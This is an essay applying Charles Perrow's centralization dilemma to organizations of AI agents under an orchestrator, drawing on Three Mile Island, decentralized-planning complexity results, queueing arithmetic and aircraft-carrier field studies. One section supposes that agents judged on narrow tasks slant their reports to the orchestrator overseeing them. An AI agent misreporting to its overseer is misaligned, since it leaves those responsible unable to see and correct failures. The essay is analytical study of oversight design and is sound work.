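# Perrow's centralization dilemma in organizations of AI agents

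## Perrow's argument and the agent organizations it is applied to

The centralization dilemma is a claim in the sociology of organizations about who should have authority when a dangerous system goes wrong. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in 1984 in *Normal Accidents*, a book about nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, ships, dams and other systems that can kill many people at once. Perrow argued that systems that can fail in unforeseen ways need people on the spot who are free to use their own judgment. He also argued that obedience to a center is necessary when trouble spreads so fast that only a prompt, coordinated response will stop it. A system with both properties needs both arrangements at the same time, and Perrow could not see how one organization could provide them.

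Perrow was writing about organizations of people. Developers now also run organizations of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely on their own. These agents can affect one another faster than a person can follow, which could make Perrow's conflict worse. The same speed could also remove the conflict if an AI central planner can change the plan about as fast as problems spread.

### Three Mile Island

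Perrow's argument grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In 1979 he wrote a background paper for the President's Commission on the accident, titled "TMI--A Normal Accident" (Perrow, 2010, *Curriculum Vitae*). He usually explained what organizations do in terms of power, but in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) he recalls quickly deciding that something else was at work in this case.

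The plant had two water circuits. In the first, high-pressure water carried heat from the reactor core to the second, where the heat made steam to drive the turbine. According to Ohio University's *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents*, on March 28, 1979, perhaps a cup of water leaked from a seal in the equipment that purifies the second circuit, and a false signal stopped the pumps there. Emergency pumps came on, but maintenance workers had closed the valves in front of them two days earlier and not reopened them. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down, as it should, but the core kept giving off heat and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, then stuck open. The control panel showed it as closed because the indicator light registered only that the command to close had been sent. These four failures took thirteen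 seconds.

Coolant was now draining out of the reactor, and other emergency pumps began forcing cold water in. The operators cut that flow back to about half. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, explains why this seemed right to them. They had no direct reading of the water level in the core. They could see pressure rising in the pressurizer, a tank that absorbs shocks in the piping, and they had been trained not to let that tank fill with water, which can seriously damage the plant. Cutting the flow uncovered the core. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had done the same thing eighteen months earlier, with the same kind of valve stuck open, but their reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity and they found the valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer then wrote a memo urging a warning to other plants. The company took nineteen months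 to send it out, and by then the accident at Three Mile Island had happened.

Operators at Three Mile Island had very little time to respond, because the plant's steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in other firms' designs. So many alarms were sounding that the operators switched some of them off, and the computer printout was at one point an hour and a half behind. More than half the core melted. Perrow concluded that "The system caused the accident, not the operators", a line *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes from his book.

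### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

In the 1981 article, Perrow still used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as synonyms. He distinguished between them in the book, and the dilemma depends on that distinction.

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, unexpected or hard to see. Perrow calls the ordinary, visible sort of interaction linear. A breakdown halfway down an assembly line stops the work after it, and anyone on the floor can see why. In a chemical plant, waste heat from one process may warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later process can affect the earlier one. The marks of a complex system that Perrow lists in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) include unrelated parts placed close together, "common-mode" connections (several components depend on one whose failure affects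 them all), feedback loops, controls that interact, readings from which operators must infer what they cannot observe, and processes that nobody fully understands.

Parts of a system can cause a lot of damage just by being close together. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a reader's collection of passages from the book's 1999 edition, includes the story of a tanker that scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped through the pump room into the hot engine room, evaporated and exploded.

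Complexity in Perrow's sense has little to do with size or sophistication. Building F-16 fighters is difficult but linear, while Perrow counts a university as complex. Complexity is also a matter of degree. Most interactions in any system are linear, and Ohio University's reviewer suggests that systems prone to these accidents may be 90 percent linear, compared with 99 percent for others.

Tight coupling is the absence of slack between parts, so that what happens in one quickly and directly affects the next. Perrow gives four marks of it:

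- Processes allow no delay. A chemical reaction will not stand by until someone has time for it.
- The steps come in a fixed sequence.
- Only one method leads to the goal, whereas a loosely coupled organization has several ways of getting there.
- There is little slack in supplies, equipment or people.

People can improvise substitutes in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one the designers must have planned them in advance. Improvisation did help at Three Mile Island, where the staff used two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling a core. One failed quickly, but the other ran for days. Perrow thought that tightly coupled systems offer few such chances.

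Where both properties are present, small failures can combine in a way that nobody understands before the effects spread. Perrow called this a normal accident, or a system accident. "Normal" here means that such accidents are bound to happen eventually, however rarely; as he put it, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." In most accidents, however, a part breaks and has the consequences anyone would expect. American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year, according to Ohio University's reviewer. Perrow estimated that about a tenth of these described accidents in his sense, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents. That makes 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all of them without serious harm to anyone.

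### The two charts

Perrow drew the two properties as the axes of a square and placed systems inside it by judgment rather than measurement, which is one reason critics have called the chart circular. Later in the book he redrew the square to show the kind of authority each type of system needs in a crisis. The table combines the two charts.

| Interactions | Coupling | Perrow's examples | Authority needed in a crisis |
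|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tight | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Central |
| Complex | Loose | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies | Local |
| Linear | Loose | Most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Either |
| Complex | Tight | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions | Central and local at once |

When part of a dam fails, the engineers generally know what is happening, even if they cannot stop it. Central control with orders prepared in advance suits this kind of trouble, which is foreseen and moves fast. Trouble in a university is often puzzling, but a dean can delay or retract a bad decision, and somebody can stand in for an absent teacher, so the people nearest the problem have time to find out what it is. In most factories, trouble is easy to see and can wait, so managers can choose either central or local control.

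Systems can also move on the chart. Separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling in air traffic, and Perrow thought that almost all systems that began as both complex and tightly coupled had found some way out of that part of the chart. The dilemma concerns the systems that remain there.

### Why one organization cannot do both

Written out as steps, the argument about complex and tightly coupled systems runs as follows.

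1. In an interactively complex system, small failures will sometimes combine in ways that no designer foresaw and no procedure covers.
2. Only people who work close to the failing parts can make sense of such a combination, and for that they need time to search and freedom to depart from the manual.
3. In a tightly coupled system failures spread quickly, and only a few responses, in a set order, will stop them.
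4. Only the top of the organization can see the state of the whole system, so the response must come from there, and the members must carry it out immediately and without question.
5. An organization cannot get the same people to obey without question and also to stop, search and decide for themselves.
6. Some systems are both interactively complex and tightly coupled.
7. Therefore no distribution of authority suits those systems.

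Perrow justified this argument in two slightly different ways. In the encyclopedia article he bases it on knowledge: those at the top have the overview, while the operators below can understand the small, odd interactions. In the book he bases it mainly on conduct. A tightly coupled system needs an immediate response from people who do not question their orders, and a complex one needs a slow, careful search by those closest to the trouble. The difference hardly matters for a power plant, where both justifications hold, but it matters for organizations whose members resemble people in only one of the two respects, knowledge or conduct.

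At the start of an emergency nobody knows whether it is ordinary or strange, so an organization can't simply obey orders in the first kind and improvise in the second. At Three Mile Island, a member of the commission pointed out, the operators had to decide about cutting back the cooling water before they could know that it was the wrong decision, and an engineer from the manufacturer agreed. New instructions did not solve the problem either. Perrow reports that the ones the manufacturer sent out after the accident proved dangerous when another plant followed them some months later, and that the manufacturer revised them back to something close to the old ones.

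The accident is weaker evidence that the people closest to the trouble can understand it. The operators at the controls misread it, blaming a spike in the reactor's pressure on a faulty instrument. By Perrow's own account, the insight that saved the rest of the core came from someone who had arrived about two hours into the accident. This suggests that it helps to bring in someone new, which is different from giving authority to the people already there. Perrow had somewhat better support from the chemical industry, where he found operators overriding automatic controls and shutting down parts of a plant by hand, though he admitted that he did not know enough about the industry to say how badly the two demands clashed there.

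He had also met the problem as an adviser. Besides the 1979 paper for the commission, he worked in 1981 on the organizational design of nuclear power stations for the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organization. In the book he recalls a group, possibly from either job, that discussed the problem repeatedly. They wanted operators to respond quickly and without question to orders from above, or to the manual, but also to diagnose problems themselves, free of remote authorities without daily experience of the plant. They thought both were necessary but "could not find a way to have both". Their failure to find a design doesn't show that none exists, and by 2001 Perrow was calling the combination "difficult, and perhaps impossible".

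Perrow found that risky systems tended to be centralized in practice, because designers and managers like to keep power at the top. He acknowledged that immediate central responses had advantages. He saw no way out of the dilemma except massive redesign, which would reduce efficiency, and he later favored splitting systems into modules so that a failure in one would not spread to the others. He thought society should abandon systems that nobody could redesign, including nuclear power.

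### Agents, orchestrators and machine speed

An AI agent here is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, receives the result, and chooses the next action, until the task is finished or the agent stops without finishing it. An agent organization is a set of agents that divide work, exchange messages and act on shared systems under some arrangement of authority.

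The two most important arrangements are central and peer structures. In a central structure, the agents report to one orchestrator, another agent that splits the task, assigns the parts, checks the results and revises the plan. In a peer structure, there is no orchestrator, and the agents decide among themselves who does what by sending messages or claiming items from a shared list. Many real arrangements fall between the two, with agents that have an orchestrator and also talk to each other.

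Such organizations often run at machine speed, meaning that their members act and influence one another too fast for a person to understand what is happening and intervene between steps. Whether they do depends on the job as well as the software. An agent that drafts a contract quickly but then waits a day for a lawyer's comments is not working at machine speed.

Suppose a company sets thirty coding agents to work on an online shop's live payment system. Each agent writes and tests its code in a private copy. At that stage the organization resembles Perrow's research firms. It is complex because nobody can foresee how the thirty pieces of work will fit together. But it is also loosely coupled, because an agent can start over, wait for another, or try a different method, and any mistake stays in that agent's copy.

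Coupling tightens when the changes go live. Paying customers cannot wait, the release steps come in a fixed order, and every part of the service reads the same database. Suppose one agent, trying to reduce failed payments, makes the shop's web page try each request up to three times. A second agent does the same in the payment program behind the page, and a third in the program that talks to the database. Each change is sensible and passes its tests, but when the database slows down briefly, one customer click can become 27 requests (3 × 3 × 3), which slow the database further. A fourth agent, responsible for keeping the service healthy, restarts the payment program, which loads a large amount of data from the same database as it starts. The agent's log shows that the restart command went out but not the state of the database, much as the light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent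 to the valve but not the valve's position.

By Perrow's criteria, this moment belongs in the same category as nuclear plants. The interactions are unplanned and hard to see, the problem makes itself worse, and all of this may happen before an engineer can open the right screen. The company has one kind of slack that a reactor lacks, because it can usually restore the previous version of the code, but this is no longer simple once the new version has changed the stored data.

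On one view, the dilemma is sharper in organizations of AI agents because both of Perrow's demands, for central control and for local discretion, grow stronger together. Thirty agents create new interactions faster than thirty people would, and there is less time both to find out what is wrong and to give orders. The orchestrator knows the service mostly through reports, and an agent writing a report will tend to leave out a change that looked trivial, such as making three tries instead of one. Sending the orchestrator everything may not help. In 1981 Perrow considered a similar idea for the nuclear industry, and thought that wiring all its plants, laboratories and regulators into one circuit would drown them in signals. Leaving the repair to the agents on the spot is also dangerous, because each sees only its own part, and thirty separate repairs at once are thirty more changes that can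 interact.

The opposing view is that the dilemma depends on human limitations. Perrow's center lacked detail because reports had to pass up through offices, like the memo that took nineteen months, and because a manager can read only so much. An orchestrator can read the reports of all thirty agents and the service's own logs. It can then practice central replanning, which means revising the whole organization's plan in one place, using reports from all its parts. If it needs more detail, it can send an agent to investigate and get an answer in seconds or minutes. The clash of habits may also disappear, since an agent can obey an order to stop and then an order to search without years of drill in either. People who hold this view reject steps 2 and 5 of the argument, but they can still accept Perrow's account of how failures combine and spread.

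Perrow knew an older form of this answer. Engineers in the American space program thought that people close to a disturbance could not act fast enough or understand enough to cope, and that machines and managers should take over as many of their tasks as possible. On the first Project Mercury flights, the lone astronaut could do little beyond firing small thrusters and pressing an abort button. Perrow met the idea again when the Pentagon planned to have every soldier, pilot, drone and general share what they saw over one network. According to a short news item, *net war questioned* (2003), he objected that generals would end up micromanaging battles, and that a "fog of systems" might replace the fog of war. An orchestrator might not micromanage, but it would still have to find the three retries among everything the thirty agents send it, and send out new orders before the database goes down.

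## Theory: does faster central planning remove the conflict?

### The case for escape

People who think fast central replanning removes Perrow's dilemma expect the orchestrator to find the cause of a failure before the failure spreads far. An agent can send its complete record in a second or two. Suppose the orchestrator then needs ten seconds to read thirty such records, test two or three explanations and write new orders. It can search carefully for the cause in an emergency so fast that a human crew could only have followed the manual. No agent has to deliberate and obey at the same time, because the orchestrator deliberates and the other agents carry out its orders a few seconds later.

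Central structures are already among the most widely used arrangements of agents, according to *InconLens* (2026). Extra speed should also help with both of Perrow's demands. Siggelkow and Rivkin's *Speed and Search* (2005) simulated firms with several departments and found that they had to improve quickly in turbulent surroundings and search broadly in complex ones. A planner that searches ten times faster can search more broadly and still finish sooner.

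### What free and instant communication is worth

This view has mathematical support. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, asked how hard it is to plan for a team whose members each see only part of the situation. At each step in their model, every agent receives its own observation and picks an action. The actions together determine the chances of what happens next, and the whole team shares one reward. A plan gives each agent an action for every sequence of observations it could have received so far. The problem is to decide whether any plan earns at least a certain expected reward within a fixed number of steps.

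The answer depends heavily on what each agent knows. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), Pynadath and Tambe added messages to the model and worked out what happens when sending them carries no penalty. The table combines the two sets of results. "Efficient" means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

| Who plans, and with what knowledge | Class of problem | Efficient method? |
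|---|---|---|
| One planner sees everything | P-complete | Yes |
| One planner, and part of the situation is hidden | PSPACE-complete | Probably none |
| Two or more agents see different things and exchange nothing | NEXP-complete | Provably none |
| The same agents exchange everything for free, and together see the whole situation | P-complete | Yes |
| The same agents exchange everything for free, but part of the situation is hidden from all of them | PSPACE-complete | Probably none |

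Bernstein and colleagues proved the hard case by turning a tiling puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a board of a given size can be covered with a few types of tile, under rules about which types may lie next to each other. The board can be enormous, since about thirty binary digits are enough to specify a side of a billion squares. In the planning version, two squares are picked at random, and each of two agents sees one of them and must name a tile for it. The team loses if the two answers break the rules. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be safe only if they have agreed beforehand on a legal tiling of the entire board. If they could compare squares before answering, they would need only two tiles that fit together.

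This strongly supports the case for escaping the dilemma. When messages are free and instant, a team is no harder to direct than a single agent. Pynadath and Tambe also proved that when messages are free, no policy does better than having every agent report everything it observes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) still cites the hardness result as the reference point for teams.

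The results assume, among other things, that agents share a goal, which is roughly true of real agents working for one owner. They also concern finding the exact best plan in the worst case, while a company that wants its payment system running again can settle for a good plan. Both facts make decentralized control look less hopeless than the table suggests.

Other assumptions make central control look easier than it is. The planner starts with a complete list of the probabilities of every outcome for every combination of actions. Thirty agents with two options each have about a billion combinations at every step, so a method that is efficient relative to the length of the list can still take far too long. The list must also be correct, but the unforeseen interactions that worried Perrow would be missing from it or wrong.

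The messages must also be free and immediate. In an earlier version of the paper, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman give the example of two robots pushing a box, which may lose pushing time whenever they stop to communicate. When messages are not free, planning is as hard in the worst case as with no messages at all, according to Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011). Delay also makes planning harder. Bernstein and colleagues discuss an older planning method for teams that share what they know every K steps, and the number of situations it must consider grows doubly exponentially with K. The simplest such function, 2^(2^K), is 16 at K = 2, 65,536 at K = 4, and a 78-digit number at K = 8. Agents that take dozens of actions between reports are therefore far from the easy case of free, immediate messages.

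### A race between response and spread

In a tightly coupled system, delay also does damage directly. How much damage depends on two times. The spread time is the time a failure takes to double the number of parts it affects. The response time runs from the first sign of a failure until a corrective action takes effect. If one part has failed at the first sign, two have failed after one spread time, four after two and eight after three. By the time the correction works, the number of doublings is the response time divided by the spread time, so

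affected parts = 2^(response time / spread time),

up to the total number of parts.

Suppose a service has 10,000 parts, and once a failure starts, the number of failed parts doubles every 10 seconds. The response takes 30 seconds. Of those, 20 seconds go to a fixed step that faster planning cannot shorten, such as waiting for a person's approval or for a program to restart. The agents spend the other 10 seconds reading reports, finding the cause and sending orders.

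| What changes | Spread time | Response time | Parts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 s | 20 + 10 = 30 s | 8 |
| The agents work ten times faster | 10 s | 20 + 1 = 21 s | about 4 |
| The fixed step is ten times faster too | 10 s | 2 + 1 = 3 s | about 1.2 |
| The agents and the spread are ten times faster, but the fixed step is not | 1 s | 20 + 1 = 21 s | all 10,000 |
| Everything is ten times faster | 1 s | 2 + 1 = 3 s | 8 |

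In the fourth case the formula gives 2^21, or about two million, which is far more than the number of parts. The failure reaches the last part after little more than 13 seconds, while the fixed step is still under way. When everything is ten times faster, the damage is the same as at the start, because it depends on the ratio of the two times.

A tenfold faster planner only halves the damage in this example because the fixed step takes up most of the response. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Even a planner that needed no time would only cut the response from 30 seconds to 20. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, found the same limit when they gave teams of one to five agents twenty programming subtasks. When most subtasks depended on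 earlier ones, adding agents barely increased speed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to human thought, which remains a serial step however many agents work around it.

The kind of fixed step also affects the choice between central and local authority. A restart takes equally long whoever orders it, so local agents save no time on it by acting on their own. But the company decides who needs approval. If it requires approval for the orchestrator's orders but not for local agents' actions, local action starts with a lead of 20 seconds, or two doublings.

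The formula can also be solved for the time available for the search. To limit the damage to eight parts, the whole response must take no more than three spread times. If the spread time is 10 seconds and the fixed step takes 20, that leaves 10 seconds for the search. If the spread time is 6 seconds, no time is left to search, because the fixed step alone takes longer than the 18 seconds allowed.

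Suppose that a human team needs ten minutes to find the cause of a failure and an orchestrator needs ten seconds, with the same fixed step for both. People can then limit the damage to eight parts only if the spread time is at least about three and a half minutes, while the orchestrator can do so if it is at least 10 seconds. For systems with spread times between those two limits, Perrow's conflict is real for people and largely disappears for agents. Below 10 seconds, it remains for both. A company that hands the work to agents may also move its system closer to the 10-second limit, if the agents' changes make failures spread faster.

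The doubling formula covers only chains of failures that grow. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes these chains by the average number of further failures each failure causes. If this number is below 1, the chain dies out. At one half, for instance, a single failure leads to an average of two in all, including itself, and a slow response does little harm. Doubling requires a number above 1. The formula also assumes that the first sign comes when only one part has failed. If 64 parts have already failed by then, the 30-second response in the starting case ends with 512 failed parts instead of 8.

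### How many reports one planner can handle

The ten seconds of agents' work depend on how busy the orchestrator is. Suppose that each of N agents sends r reports per second and that the orchestrator takes c seconds to deal with each one. Every second then brings N × r × c seconds of work, so Nrc is the share of the time that the orchestrator is busy. If reports arrive at random moments and the handling times vary randomly around c, a standard result from the theory of queues applies. A new report finds Nrc / (1 − Nrc) others ahead of it on average. Adding the time for the report itself gives

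delay = c / (1 − Nrc).

If c is 2 seconds and r is 0.004 per second, each agent reports about every four minutes. With 100 agents, the orchestrator is busy 80 percent of the time, and on average a new report has four ahead of it and is delayed 10 seconds. With 120 agents, the orchestrator is busy 96 percent of the time, and the averages rise to 24 reports and 50 seconds. At 125 agents the queue grows without limit. If these delays replace the agents' work in the earlier example, going from 100 to 120 agents lengthens the response from 30 seconds to 70 and increases the damage from 8 parts to 128.

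The load also rises above the average when something goes wrong, because that is when agents have the most to report. If all 100 agents report a failure at the same instant, the orchestrator reaches the last report after 200 seconds. At Three Mile Island, a similar flood of alarms put the computer printout an hour and a half behind.

Measurements suggest that agents bunch their messages even in ordinary work. Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems*, ran a team of four agents 500 times in each of three arrangements and recorded when calls reached their shared language model. In the central arrangement, one agent proposed an answer and the rest reviewed it simultaneously. More than half of the gaps between calls were shorter than 50 milliseconds, although the average gap was several seconds. Lamagna and colleagues rejected random arrival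 for all three arrangements. Reports that bunch like this wait longer than the formula predicts. But the team was small and the calls went to a model, so the measurements don't show how long an orchestrator's queue would be.

A language model orchestrator can read many reports in a single pass, while a person would read them one by one. The formula leaves out this advantage, which could shorten the queue a great deal. But reading more at once can lower the quality of the decision. In *Team of Thoughts* (2026), an orchestrator could call on 25 other agents, and its performance eventually fell as more of them answered at a time, because it could no longer combine their answers well. Taking two answers at a time worked reliably.

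Another remedy is to run several copies of the orchestrator. If two copies split the 120 agents, each would be busy 48 percent of the time, and the average delay would fall from 50 seconds to about 4. But each copy would read only half of the reports. If the agents that added the three retries report to different copies, neither copy sees the whole pattern, and the two may send out conflicting orders. To prevent this, they have to share what they know and agree on a plan, which adds to the response time. With ten copies, checking between every pair takes 45 exchanges.

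*Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (2025) gives some idea of how much time agents need to reach agreement, though it studied ordinary agents rather than copies of a planner. With up to 500 agents, coordination took less than 10 percent of the computing time. With more, the rounds of agreement took most of the running time, and people occasionally had to step in to break a deadlock.

Using identical copies does not help much. In the model of Bernstein and colleagues, the planner writes all the agents' rules together, so the difficulty comes from not knowing what a teammate has seen, rather than how it reasons. A copy of the same program doesn't know what its teammates have seen either. Copies that have partial views and exchange information slowly are again a decentralized team, although a smaller one. Layers of orchestrators need fewer exchanges, but each layer passes a summary upward,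 and summaries leave out trivial-looking changes like the third retry.

### Acting faster on a wrong picture

An orchestrator with no queue and no fixed step will still issue wrong orders if it misunderstands the failure. The operators at Three Mile Island acted promptly and followed their training when they cut the cooling water, but their readings had misled them about the reactor's condition. Acting faster would only have uncovered the core sooner.

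The same can happen in the online shop. Suppose the orchestrator sees the load on the database climbing and finds the restart command in the log. It concludes that the payment program is healthy and that customers are buying more, so it starts extra copies of the program. Each new copy adds to the load, as the restart did, so the orchestrator starts more. It could repeat this cycle several times before an engineer reads the first alert.

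Engineers have seen a version of this in automatic controllers. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes bursting, a problem in controllers that adjust their own model of a plant from measurements. While the plant runs smoothly, the measurements carry too little information to keep the model accurate, and its estimates drift. After a long calm, the controller suddenly makes the plant oscillate. The oscillation supplies the missing information, the model corrects itself, and the calm returns. Designers could not predict bursting because it happened only when the controller was running the real plant. The controller reacts quickly throughout, but its model is wrong for most of the calm.

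Pynadath and Tambe's results support the same conclusion. When part of the situation is hidden from every agent, complete and free reporting still leaves the team with the harder problem of planning without seeing everything. When the agents can observe nothing, communication has no effect. An orchestrator that reads every report can combine what the agents know separately, but it still lacks whatever none of them has noticed. Perrow's claim about local knowledge covers both scattered knowledge and unnoticed facts, and fast central planning addresses only the scattered knowledge. Local authority doesn't supply the unnoticed facts either, as the misreadings in the control room at Three Mile Island show.

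Defenders of central planning can reasonably reply that a fast planner also discovers its mistakes sooner. If the orchestrator can check the effects of its orders and undo them, it can treat each wrong order as an experiment. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of being right, the probability that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 83 percent (1 − 0.7^5).

The reply depends on the attempts being independent, quick and harmless. An orchestrator that has never learned about the retries may produce five explanations that all leave them out, and the fifth attempt is then no more promising than the first. At 21 seconds each, as in the second row of the timing table, five attempts take 105 seconds. By then a failure that doubles every 10 seconds has reached about 1,450 parts. In an interactively complex system, a wrong order is also one more change that can combine with the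 others. Quick trial and error therefore works best where a failure spreads slowly and the orchestrator can test explanations on a copy of the system. Current orchestrators may also lose track of a situation over many attempts. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) traces the failures of agent teams mainly to orchestrators that lose their overview during long tasks.

### When the reports are slanted

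An orchestrator can also be misinformed because the agents that report to it have their own aims. Economists have studied this problem in firms, where division managers know their local conditions and slant what they tell headquarters. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) works out when a firm should let such managers decide for themselves.

Their firm has two divisions. Each needs a decision, d1 or d2, that suits its local conditions, θ1 or θ2, which only its own manager knows. The two decisions should also be close to each other. The profit of division 1, apart from a constant, is

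−(d1 − θ1)² − δ(d1 − d2)²,

and the profit of division 2 has the same form. The number δ measures how much coordination matters compared with local fit. Each manager gives the profit of his own division a weight λ and the profit of the other division the remaining 1 − λ. At λ = 1/2 managers care about both equally, and at λ = 1 they care only about their own. Under centralization, headquarters wants the highest total profit, hears from both managers and makes both decisions. Under decentralization, the managers talk to each other and then decide separately.

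Alonso and colleagues showed that decentralization can do better than centralization even when coordination matters a great deal. If the bias λ is above 1/2 but below 17/28, or about 0.61, decentralization does better however large the need for coordination δ is. It also does better with any amount of bias if δ is small enough. Centralization does better only when both bias and the need for coordination are large.

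The reason is that when coordination matters more, headquarters gives less weight to local conditions and imposes a compromise, so each manager exaggerates more. When the managers talk to each other instead, they listen more closely as coordination matters more, so each gains less by exaggerating. At λ = 0.6, the paper's formulas imply that as δ rises from 1 to 10, the amount by which a manager would like to overstate his conditions to headquarters rises from about 13 percent to 19 percent. The amount by which he would like to overstate them to the other manager falls from about 26 percent to 21 percent.

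The paper's assumptions fit people better than AI agents, so its objection to giving an orchestrator control over agents with their own tasks is weaker than it looks. Alonso and colleagues assume that managers favor their own divisions, partly because their careers depend on them. At λ = 1/2 the two structures do equally well, and an owner who gives all the agents the same goal would be at that point, but owners do not always manage this. An agent told to reduce failed payments and judged only on that task may act much like a manager with λ above 1/2.

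Alonso and colleagues also assume that nobody can check what the managers say, but an orchestrator can read an agent's log instead of relying on the agent's account. Their firm can choose who makes each decision, but it can't commit the decision-maker to using the reports in a particular way. The owner of an agent organization can write such a rule into the software. Alonso and colleagues note that in theories where organizations can commit to such rules, centralization always does at least as well as decentralization.

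So the usual economic case for local authority is weaker for agents than for managers. In a later paper, *Organizing to Adapt and Compete*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2015) weaken it for firms too. They found that a centralized firm can adapt better to local conditions even when the managers below know more about them and have almost no conflict of interest with headquarters. This gives only limited support to fast central planning, because their 2008 model has no queue of reports and no failure that spreads while headquarters is deciding. Bernstein and colleagues study the opposite situation, in which agents share one goal and differ only in what they know.

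### Does the structure change the system?

Perrow mostly treated complexity and coupling as properties of a technology, to which authority has to adapt. Williams and Yampolskiy instead write that decentralizing an organization lowers its coupling and raises its complexity, while centralizing does the reverse. If they are right, neither structure resolves the dilemma, because each reduces one problem and worsens the other. They make the claim in two sentences, without measurements, and it is only partly right.

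The best-supported part of the argument is that decentralization adds complexity. Thirty agents that report to one orchestrator have 30 lines of communication, while thirty that all talk to each other have 435. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) argues more generally that decentralization makes networks of agents robust but also makes their interactions hard to predict, even when each agent follows simple rules.

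It is less clear that centralization removes complexity. An orchestrator can cut the number of conversations, but the three retries interacted through the database, and they would do so under any arrangement of authority. Every other agent also comes to depend on the orchestrator. Perrow listed such common-mode connections as a feature of complex systems, so by his criteria centralization can add complexity as well as remove it.

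The weakest claim is that decentralization loosens coupling. Agents can be tightly coupled through a shared system even without a center. In the experiment by Lamagna and colleagues, agents that all messaged one another directly made about 1.4 calls per second to the shared model, compared with 0.2 in the central arrangement. The calls were shorter, but the model still had to process text about three times as fast.

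Agents that run on the same model can also be coupled, because the same input can lead all of them into the same mistake at the same time. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists this kind of failure as a risk for both orchestrated and distributed teams. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) construct a scenario in which trading agents in an electricity market follow one another and make prices volatile, though no center gives them orders. The scenario is hypothetical, but it is enough to show that removing the center does not by itself create slack.

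Williams and Yampolskiy have a better case when they say that centralization tightens coupling. Mieczkowski and colleagues point out that in a team with fixed assignments, one slow agent can hold up all the others, while agents that choose their own tasks can work around it. But an orchestrator can also add slack, for example by spacing the thirty releases ten minutes apart so that each one shows its effects before the next goes out. If thirty independent agents each release as soon as their own tests pass, all the releases may go live within the same minute.

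## Field studies of human organizations that tried to have both

Perrow doubted that any organization could combine central control with local judgment. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying some that seemed to. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that she started the work with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, and that Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist then in Texas, soon joined them. They chose three organizations that did dangerous work every day and very rarely had a disaster: the electricity grid of Pacific Gas and Electric, American air traffic control, and flight operations on the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Researchers came to call such places high-reliability organizations.

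### Who gives the orders on a flight deck

The carriers were the most extreme of the three. One senior officer told the group to imagine San Francisco's airport shrunk to one short runway and one gate, with planes taking off and landing at the same time and at half the normal interval. The runway rocks, salt water and oil cover everything, and live bombs lie around. The crew are twenty-year-olds, half of whom had never seen an airplane up close.

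*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that crews on Navy aircraft carriers behaved more like colleagues during flight operations, despite a steep formal hierarchy. The researchers had expected the Navy to run a carrier by the book, with a steady stream of formal orders. Officers from many units planned the next day's flights by arguing with one another in person and by phone, and a superior settled the matter only in the rare case of a deadlock. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the authority, and the duty, to stop flight operations at once without asking anyone. A superior might criticize the decision later, but the sailor would not be punished for being wrong and was often publicly congratulated for being right.

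On a flight deck, trouble can spread so fast that an order from the top would arrive too late, so the Navy lets whoever sees the danger decide. This is close to the opposite of what Perrow expected, because he argued that fast-spreading trouble calls for orders from the top.

The crews also checked each other constantly. Cables across the deck catch a landing plane, and four engines below hold the cables. Separate teams in different compartments set each engine by hand for the plane's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening to the settings over the radio, and two other stations repeated them. It sounded like chatter to an outsider, but experienced sailors were listening for anything that did not fit. By its 250,000th landing, in April 1987, the USS Enterprise had made about a million of these settings and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong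 one.

*Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991), the best-known account of how authority moved in these organizations, describes three modes of working.

| Mode | What triggers it | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary demand | Superiors, through rank and standard procedures |
| High-tempo | Demand near its peak, as when a carrier launches and lands many planes or a rush of flights enters one controller's airspace | Those with the most skill at the task, whatever their rank |
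| Emergency | Signs of a particular known danger, such as a fire on deck | Whoever the rehearsed plan names for each job |

The high-tempo mode was easy to see in air traffic control. As a controller's screen filled with planes, colleagues came to watch it too and pointed out any that might get too close to each other. When traffic thinned, they left and ordinary supervision resumed.

Changing modes avoids part of Perrow's problem. He held that the same people cannot both obey without question and stop, search and decide for themselves. Aircraft carrier crews do both, but at different times. The signal to switch to high tempo is also hard to misread, because anyone can see how many planes are in the air and nobody has to diagnose a fault first.

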